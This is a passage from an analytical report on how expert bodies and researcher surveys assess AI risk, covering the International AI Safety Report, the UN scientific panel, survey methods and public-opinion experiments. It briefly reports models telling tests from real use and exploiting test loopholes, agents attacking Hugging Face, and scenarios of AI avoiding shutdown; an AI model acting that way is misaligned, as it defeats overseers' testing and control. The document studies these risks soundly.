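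Their proposals are less cautious. They want auditors inside the leading companies. They also want companies to be required to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing, how they divide their research spending and where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. They suggest controlling an acceleration by limiting how fast capabilities may grow and monitoring high-stakes experiments so that someone can stop them. Two months earlier Pachocki had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked only for work on tools that would make such control possible. Twenty people can negotiate details that a letter for more than a thousand signatories would have to leave out.

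### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to have experts write the International AI Safety Report, and the UK government chose Bengio to chair the work. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The team also publishes shorter updates, such as one on risk management in November 2025 (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

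The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first report, and Bengio and colleagues describe how they reviewed the second edition. Together they give this sequence:

1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers, of whom there are now more than 30, as well as a group of senior advisers.
2. The writers draft their parts, and outside specialists in each subject comment on the early drafts.
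3. The team combines the parts into one draft and sends it to the senior advisers, to an advisory panel that governments nominate, and to companies and civil society organisations.
4. The writers and the chair consider the comments and incorporate those they find appropriate.
5. The chair makes the final decision on the content, including the wording.

Governments take part only in the third step, through the people they nominate. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues count one nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. According to a UK government list from July 2025, Canada nominated its chief science adviser and Brazil nominated a professor from the University of São Paulo. China nominated someone for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not.

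Under the 2024 rules, the chair and the secretariat should seek consensus when the panel disagrees about a passage. If they fail, the chair decides. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final version may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government's nominee can record an objection this way but cannot block a sentence. The UK government wrote these rules for the first report and wanted them reviewed before later ones. For the second edition, Bengio again had ultimate responsibility, and the panel gave "technical feedback only".

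The report must also describe disagreements among experts outside the process. The February 2026 edition records the views of both sceptics and worried experts on loss of control, without choosing between them. It is firmer about the difficulty of testing. It reports that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before releasing a model. This matters for loss of control because a safety test is of little use if the model behaves differently afterwards.

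### The UN panel and its first report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) in 2025, and in February 2026 it appointed 40 members for three years. They come from all five UN regional groups, with two each from the United States and China. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

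The panel's members had to work quickly. They first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. In between, they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Staff of the United Nations University helped draft and edit the report and answered to the panel on matters of substance.

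The text shows signs of haste. The members write in the summary that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. Later they put the figure at roughly 60 per cent of employment in the United States and compare it with 1940. They list the same edition of the International AI Safety Report twice in their references, under different numbers. They affirm in the disclaimer their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where they presumably meant "unanimous". These slips make it doubtful that 40 people considered every line carefully, but they don't undermine the main conclusions.

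The panel is blunter about loss of control than the February report. Its members write that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give these systems more freedom to act, that current oversight can't manage this risk adequately, and that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". They think the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They don't estimate how likely such outcomes are, and their summary doesn't mention human extinction.

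The General Assembly asked the panel to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its members wrote a passage on loss of control without mentioning the experts who find it implausible. The February report does mention them, and Bengio led the work on both texts. Someone who read only the UN text could easily think that specialists had settled the question.

Neither assessment covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which took place later in July. The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The panel can publish short thematic briefs before then, and probably needs to if governments are to rely on it, because the field changes so much in a year.

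### How the climate panel differs

The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments much more power over the text. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates must then agree by consensus on every line of each summary for policymakers. The scientists attend to keep the summary consistent with the full report, but delegates can still remove material. In 2014, for example, they took graphs comparing the emissions of different groups of countries out of one summary.

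| Text | Who chooses the authors | Who settles the wording | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statements | The organisers | The participants | Nothing directly |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | The chair | Nominate advisers, who may comment and record dissent |
| UN panel's report | The General Assembly | The panel's members | Appoint the members and limit the subject |
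| IPCC summaries | IPCC officials, mainly from government nominations | Government delegates, with the scientists present | Block a sentence |

Line-by-line approval is slow and gives governments a chance to weaken the scientific findings, but a government can't easily reject a sentence it has approved. Governments have made no comparable commitment to either of the AI assessments. The UN panel's disclaimer states that its report does not represent the views of the United Nations.

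Governments have also influenced the UN report through the panel's mandate. The General Assembly restricted the panel to non-military matters, so the panel left out autonomous weapons and treated the military side of chemical and biological misuse as outside its remit. Any delegate who wanted these subjects excluded did not need to dispute the report's wording.

Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could amend the panel's report by a two-thirds vote on each change. The council would aim for consensus on the final version but could also approve it by a two-thirds vote. The initiative thought this would bring political support, and acknowledged that the IPCC may work differently.

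The voting rule affects which sentences a group can include in a joint text. If each of 40 members has a 98 per cent chance of accepting a given sentence, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 accept it is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. The chance that they all accept ten such sentences is about 3 in 10,000. Under a two-thirds rule, which requires only 27 votes, each sentence is almost certain to pass. Real members persuade each other and trade concessions, so they do better. But a group that insists on unanimity will still have to weaken or drop many sentences that nearly every member believes. The UN panel avoided this problem by asking its members for only "broad" agreement, so readers can't tell which sentences some of the 40 rejected.

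The IPCC's approval process would probably work badly for AI at present. Climate scientists had decades of measurements to defend in such negotiations, and a delay of a few months did not make their findings obsolete, whereas an AI assessment can be out of date within weeks. The countries that host the leading AI companies would also have a strong reason to object to unwelcome sentences.

### Objections to the two assessments

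Critics of these texts could point first to Bengio's part in them. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and co-wrote both the Science paper and the paper on an intelligence explosion. He also co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Under the rules for the first report, he had the final say on its scope, writers and wording. Of the 14 people in the report's secretariat, nine are at the UK's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

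The choice of scope can tilt a report even if every sentence in it is true. The 2025 International AI Safety Report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition was narrowed to risks that arise from the most capable systems. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that the UN panel would cover the wider concerns. Those reasons are sensible, but the report now concentrates on the kinds of harm Bengio worries about most.

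The team holds a wider range of views than its chair. The senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, and the writing group includes his colleague Sayash Kapoor. Both are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, which existing institutions can learn to handle. They could not overrule Bengio, but they could have withdrawn their names. The text is better evidence against bias than the list of contributors. A chair who wanted to frighten governments would probably not have approved a report which concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control and noted that some experts find the whole idea implausible.

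The overlap between the texts is a harder objection to answer. Hinton and Yao signed IDAIS statements, co-wrote the Science paper and advised on the International AI Safety Report. Two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to that report too. The UN panel also cites the report repeatedly, including for the claim that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It is therefore a mistake to count the dialogues, the papers and the two assessments as separate confirmations of the danger.

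Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also reviewed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The UK government wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first edition, but also that industry leaders gave valuable input, which the writers included where needed. Both statements can be true only if "influence" means something like control. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. If the AI report did the same, readers could see which changes the companies requested and which were made.

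The UN panel lists its members' countries but not their employers, which makes it harder to check for ties to companies. Its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, none of which is an AI company.

More fundamentally, these texts depend on companies because companies hold much of the evidence. The UN panel points out that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. The paper on an intelligence explosion has the same weakness, because its most striking number comes from Anthropic, and one of its authors co-founded the company. Excluding company staff would not help, since outsiders can't measure how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, although the auditors the paper proposes could.

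The evidence on loss of control is thin in places, and the UN panel does not always make this clear. Its main passage on the subject cites no source. The panel later writes that reliable methods of control "remain underdeveloped", citing a 2015 paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The claim may well be right, but a 2015 paper can't show what methods exist in 2026. The panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as productivity and the effects on jobs. It offers these only as examples, but it leaves out loss of control, which was the most obvious one to include.

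Both groups respond to complaints about evidence with a general argument they call the evidence dilemma. If policymakers wait for conclusive evidence, they may act too late, and if they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work. This is a good reason to publish an assessment while the evidence is incomplete, but a panel should still tell readers which of its claims have little supporting evidence.

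Joint authors may also settle on wording that nobody objects to but that tells readers little. In its discussion of deepfakes and elections, the UN panel describes a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" that urged people not to vote in a primary, but doesn't identify him as Joe Biden. It recounts an annulled presidential election and names the country, Romania, only in a footnote. After noting that experts disagree about such cases, the members conclude that the cases "may point to a recurring pattern". The same 40 members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey their instructions, perhaps because they found it easier to be frank about AI agents than about events in a member state.

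## How far do AI researchers agree about the risk?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys think severe risks from AI deserve attention, but they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, when it could come and whether developers should slow down. Only a small share of researchers answer, which limits what anyone can conclude about the rest. Neither of the two official assessments counts how many researchers hold each view.

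### The newest survey

The Cybernews survey of 103 researchers ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech, 39.2 per cent wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems, 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause and 25.5 per cent wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle (2026), apparently writing about the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping" development. The first two groups add up to 54.9 per cent, though "stopping" is a little strong for a temporary pause.

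That majority is uncertain. Even if Cybernews had picked its participants at random, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 45 to 65 per cent. Playtech gives no response rate and does not explain how Cybernews found the participants. The work that qualified them included papers that had not been peer reviewed.

Many of those who want a slowdown may have misuse or effects on society in mind, rather than AI that escapes human control. Asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose misuse by people, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Another 28.2 per cent chose effects on society, such as the concentration of power, and 20.4 per cent chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29 per cent expected it to be bad.

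### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round, for which the project collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five major conferences or in one journal. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after the project removed those it had invited by mistake.

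AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts also combined the answers to three versions of the question. Of the 1,489 respondents, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

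Because the question also covers permanent disempowerment, these figures are not estimates of extinction risk alone.

The previous round, in 2023, was larger, with answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15 per cent of those invited (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the 1,321 answers to the same question. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

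The median therefore doubled in about a year, but opinion probably moved much less than that suggests. People tend to give round numbers when they estimate such chances. If 49 per cent of them answer 10 or more and many of the others answer 5, the median is 5. If two people in every hundred then move from 5 to 10, the median becomes 10. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by only about 2 points.

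Many of the 2023 respondents were optimistic about advanced AI but still saw a risk of disaster. AI Impacts found that 68 per cent thought AI able to outperform humans at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad. Nearly half of that group still put at least a 5 per cent chance on extremely bad outcomes.

The latest survey answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released interviews with 12 current and former employees of those companies. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance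 na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But the interviews can't correct the gap in the survey, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented.

### People who did not answer

Suppose that 15 per cent of the researchers invited to a survey answer it, and that 40 per cent of those who answer see a serious risk. That group makes up 0.15 × 0.40, or 6 per cent, of everyone invited. The share among all the researchers invited could then be anywhere from 6 per cent, if none of the 85 per cent who didn't answer sees a serious risk, to 91 per cent (6 + 85), if all of them do. The survey results can't narrow that range without some assumption about the researchers who didn't answer.

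The range is even wider for the latest AI Impacts survey. Only 1,489 of the 19,874 people invited answered the combined extinction questions, so the share of all those invited who would give at least a 10 per cent chance could be anywhere from about 4 to 96 per cent. The margin of error for a sample of 1,489 is only about 2.5 percentage points, but that accounts only for random sampling error, and people who answer surveys may think differently from people who ignore them.

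The extremes are not realistic, and researchers have several ways to rule them out:

- They can compare those who answered with those who did not on facts they already have, such as country, seniority and number of citations. If one group is under-represented, they can give its answers more weight. This does not help if people of the same age and country decide whether to answer according to how worried they are.
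- They can compare people who answered at once with people who needed three reminders. If the late group is less worried, the people who never answered may be less worried still.
- They can keep extinction out of the invitation, so that people do not decide whether to take part because of their views on it.
- They can pick some of the silent people at random and pursue them with phone calls and payment.

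The last method is the most expensive and usually the most informative. In the example above, suppose the researchers persuade 70 per cent of such a sample to answer, and 30 per cent of those see a serious risk. This adds 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.30, or about 18 points, to the original 6. The views of 0.85 × 0.30, or about 25 per cent, of all those invited would still be unknown. The possible range shrinks from 6–91 per cent to roughly 24–49 per cent, before allowing for sampling error. The researchers would then know that a large minority, but not a majority, saw a serious risk.

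Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey as possibly biased towards alarm. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underrate it. AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways and got similar answers, which is good evidence that no single phrase produced the result. But the respondents could have been unusually worried whichever version they read.

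Self-selection can have a large effect. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University on AI and existential risk asked their audience almost the same question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other possible reasons for the gap, including changes to the question and more than two years of AI progress. Still, people who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried about the risk than those who don't.

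An invitation to a general survey about AI selects people much less strongly than such an event does, and the survey could understate concern if worried employees of AI companies are missing. If researchers who did not respond to the AI Impacts survey were only half as likely as those who did to give a chance of disaster of 10 per cent or more, about 27 per cent of everyone invited would give such an answer. It is therefore uncertain whether most AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster, but a substantial minority would still do so even if the bias were fairly large.

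### How the question changes the answer

In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "our survey suggests not", although it adds that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. The 3 per cent figure is consistent with AI Impacts' findings, since someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of human disempowerment later this century may well name disinformation first because it is already happening.

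The AI Impacts survey shows a similar ranking. When asked about specific scenarios for the next 30 years, 83 per cent of respondents said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

Estimates of when AI will match or exceed humans depend even more on wording. AI Impacts asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer fell from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why it is so large. At least one of the two dates, and perhaps both, must be a poor guide to what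 these researchers believe.

The Cybernews respondents disagreed even about whether artificial general intelligence already existed. Cybernews defined it roughly as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3 per cent thought it already existed, but 52.4 per cent thought developers still needed a fundamental breakthrough to reach it.

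Similar headline figures can also describe very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. The latest AI Impacts median is also 10 per cent, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the study NDTV describes, counted any event that killed more than a million people or cost over $100 billion, which would include a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody.

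Some researchers think no number is justified. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that, before 2050, AI would cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to make an estimate. A median leaves out this last group, and makes the people who give numbers look more representative than they are.

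### Why researchers disagree

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examines the beliefs behind these estimates. Field emailed mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, and again only about 10 per cent responded, 111 in all. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

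Field found that people who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off an AI that misbehaved. He calls this the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with the "uncontrollable agent" view, whose supporters expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and want more safety research.

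Field's results do not quite establish his conclusion that experts cluster into two viewpoints. He linked beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25, but at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in another. Such correlations could also arise if researchers were spread along a range between the two views, with most of them near the middle. On whether catastrophic risks were overstated, academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57, both fairly close to the neutral 3.

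Safety researchers disagreed strongly with the same statement, averaging 1.57. But only about ten took part, and most came from the fellowship programme at Cambridge where Field did the research, so their answers can't be taken to represent safety researchers in general.

A third of the respondents had either never heard of the alignment problem (the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or knew only its name. The same was true of 63 per cent for instrumental convergence. The other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, so the figure of 21 per cent in Field's abstract can't be right. The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

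If ignorance were the main cause of disagreement, discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were 11 AI specialists who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records on other questions. For eight weeks they read and debated each other's arguments.

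Two months of discussion barely changed the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, so the worried group still thought the catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that answering one of the strongest cruxes would close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics wanted very strong evidence before accepting that something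 unprecedented would happen, while the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments about what very capable systems would do.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included huge falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent and the worried group 40 per cent. Many of the sceptics therefore doubted that AI would destroy humanity within the century but did not think it was safe.

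The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. But it is strong evidence against both the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments properly and the idea that worried experts have never heard a good objection.

### Claims with wide agreement and claims without it

| Claim | Survey | Share who agreed |
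|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Field | 78% |
| There should be more AI safety research | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 72% |
| Self-improving AI could plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years | Cybernews, October 2026 | 64% |
| The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 10% | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 51% |
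| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | Field | 43% |
| A slower global pace would be best for the next five years | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 34% |
| A faster global pace would be best for the next five years | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 34% |

Researchers agree most widely that the risk deserves attention. The academics, industry staff and safety researchers in Field's survey all agreed on average that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 78 per cent of respondents accepted that statement and 43 per cent thought the risks overstated, at least a fifth must have believed both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of a reactor accident and still want nuclear engineers to worry about one.

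Researchers probably also widely agree that current safeguards are inadequate, though the evidence for this is less direct. The 72 per cent who want more safety research presumably think there is too little of it now, but some of them may consider today's systems safe enough and want the research for later ones.

Researchers agree much less about remedies. In the AI Impacts survey, as many favoured a faster pace as a slower one, and 29 per cent preferred the current pace, though support for a much slower pace had grown from 5 to 9 per cent. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent supported it.

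In the Cybernews survey, 55 per cent of respondents wanted to slow or pause development of the most advanced systems. Researchers may have changed their minds after the incidents of summer 2026, but this result is not directly comparable with the AI Impacts survey, which had different respondents and asked which global pace would make them most optimistic. Finding out whether opinion has shifted would require putting the same question to the same kind of researchers again.

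### When agreement is evidence

Experts may agree widely on a claim for reasons other than its truth. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that we should treat a consensus as a sign of knowledge only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions that make other explanations less likely. The evidence should come from several independent lines, so that one mistake can't account for the agreement. The people who agree should be socially diverse, so that a shared interest or prejudice can't account for it. They should also share standards of evidence and basic concepts, since otherwise they may only appear to agree.

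There is fairly good independent evidence that the risk deserves attention. Experiments show AI systems learning goals their designers did not intend, and the attack on Hugging Face showed agents causing harm outside a laboratory. The potential for misuse is a separate reason for attention that doesn't depend on AI systems having goals. There is much less independent evidence for any particular probability of extinction. Such estimates rest mainly on theoretical arguments about systems that nobody has built, and Field's results suggest that many researchers who supply the estimates have never studied those arguments. Some may be repeating what better-known colleagues say, whether those colleagues are worried or dismissive.

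In the Cybernews survey, 43.7 per cent of respondents were from Europe, 26.2 per cent from Asia and 21.4 per cent from North America, so agreement among them is unlikely to reflect the politics of one country. But nearly all of these surveys recruit people who work on AI, who may share an interest in believing that their subject is important. That would lead them to overstate both its benefits and its dangers. Agreement among epidemiologists, military planners and economists would be a useful check.

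The case for a consensus is weakest on shared standards. Researchers who give dates 56 years apart for similar-sounding events do not have a settled concept of what they are predicting. After eight weeks, the participants in the adversarial collaboration understood each other's arguments but still disagreed about what should count as good evidence. Even if a later survey found that 90 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent, that would be hard to treat as knowledge while they disagreed about how anyone could arrive at such a number.

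## Have the statements changed public opinion?

Nobody has shown that the expert statements changed public opinion about AI. Many people agree with the warnings in polls, and in experiments, reading about extinction risk makes people somewhat more concerned. But the sharpest reported rise in public attention came within a week, apparently after an Anthropic employee resigned in September 2026.

A poll that finds agreement with a statement does not show that the statement caused it, because people may have agreed beforehand or learned to worry from films or from using chatbots. To measure a statement's effect, researchers need to know what similar people who never saw it think. The best method is to choose at random who reads the statement and then compare the two groups. A weaker method is to survey the same people before and after they read it. Comparing polls of different people is weaker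 still, because any difference may come from the sample or the wording.

### Polls that reuse the 2023 wording

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports two polls that asked people whether they agreed with the exact sentence in the *Statement on AI Risk*. YouGov polled 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, two months after the statement appeared, and 70 per cent agreed. The Harvard Undergraduate Association polled 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and about 40 per cent agreed.

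Neither poll can show an effect, because neither pollster had asked the question before the statement came out. The lower figure in 2024 doesn't mean support fell, since Harvard undergraduates are not a sample of US voters. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, especially statements that commit them to as little as this one does.

### A public event at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments Kestin had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and 89 of the roughly 180 people who came completed both surveys.

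The survey repeated AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, but with the added assumption that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median exaggerates the change, as it does in the AI Impacts surveys. Here, this is because people chose from seven ranges and the study used the midpoint of each. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

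Newcomers to the subject changed their answers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one, but ten people are too few to show much about experts in general. The newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or they may not yet have heard the best replies.

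The people surveyed had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in its title, and 93 per cent of them already agreed with the 2023 sentence. After the talk, 96 per cent agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. No comparison group heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Although the survey was anonymous, people may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The study suggests that an hour of argument can move interested people a little, but someone who sees a headline about an open letter gets far less argument.

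### How expert agreement could change minds

An open letter might work without any argument, simply by showing people that experts are worried. Psychologists have studied this mostly for climate change, using consensus messaging, which means telling people what share of experts agree in order to change their beliefs. The theory behind it is the gateway belief model, which has three steps:

1. A person reads that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and raises their estimate of how many scientists agree.
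2. Because of the higher estimate, the person believes more firmly that climate change is real and caused by humans, and worries about it more.
3. The stronger belief and worry make the person more willing to support action.

Researchers measure each step separately. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, for example, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate what percentage of climate scientists agree. They then rated their own belief, worry and support for action on seven-point scales.

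In the broadest test, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) assigned 10,527 people to read the 97 per cent message, a longer version of it or an unrelated text. Their paper, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, reports the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0 means that the average reader of the message scores higher than 50 per cent of the people who did not read it. The last column of the table gives this percentage for each effect.

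| What the 97 per cent message changed | Effect (*d*) | Share of non-readers below the average reader |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message clearly corrected people's idea of what scientists think, but it had little effect on their own views. Two earlier reviews, which pooled mostly American studies, found similar effects: 0.56 on perceived agreement and 0.09 to 0.12 on beliefs and worry. Većkalov and colleagues could not rule out an effect of zero on support for action.

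The last step is so weak because the effect shrinks at each step. If each step passes on a fifth of the previous step's change, 0.47 becomes about 0.09 and then about 0.02, which is close to what the experiment found. A campaign that repeated the message for years might do better than a single reading. The first step can also lower perceived agreement. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes studies in which people lowered their estimate of scientists' agreement after reading material from sceptical organisations or watching a video about a climate conspiracy.

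No published experiment appears to have tested a consensus message about AI risk, so nobody knows whether these figures apply to AI. One reason to expect a larger effect is that the climate message worked best on people who had not seen it before, and probably few people have seen a figure for agreement among AI researchers.

But AI risk campaigners cannot report agreement as high as the 97 per cent of climate scientists who say that humans are causing climate change. When Većkalov and colleagues added to the climate message that 88 per cent of experts consider climate change a crisis, belief, worry and support did not increase further. They suggest that 88 per cent may be too low to convince people, although many participants also already had a fairly accurate idea of that figure. AI researchers agree less than that even on mild claims. In Severin Field's survey, 78 per cent agreed that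 technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The climate message also works by correcting a mistake, since 72 per cent of participants had underestimated how much scientists agree. If people already believe that nearly all AI researchers fear extinction, an accurate message would lower their estimate. The *Statement on AI Risk* avoids this problem by listing its signatories without giving the share of researchers they represent.

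An experiment on the statement would be cheap. Researchers could show one random group the statement with its signatories' names, a second group the statement alone and a third group nothing. The difference in opinion between the first two groups would show how much the experts' names add to the statement's effect.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics, including Emily Bender, think the warnings change public opinion for the worse. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom.

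Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about either catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

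The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. These experiments are the best causal evidence that extinction warnings affect people's beliefs, and the effect is modest.

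The results on whether the headlines distract people from present harms are mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the larger third experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, a difference that could easily be chance. Other measures rose slightly or did not change. The phrase "do not distract" in the paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi are more accurate in their results, where they report no consistent evidence of distraction. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

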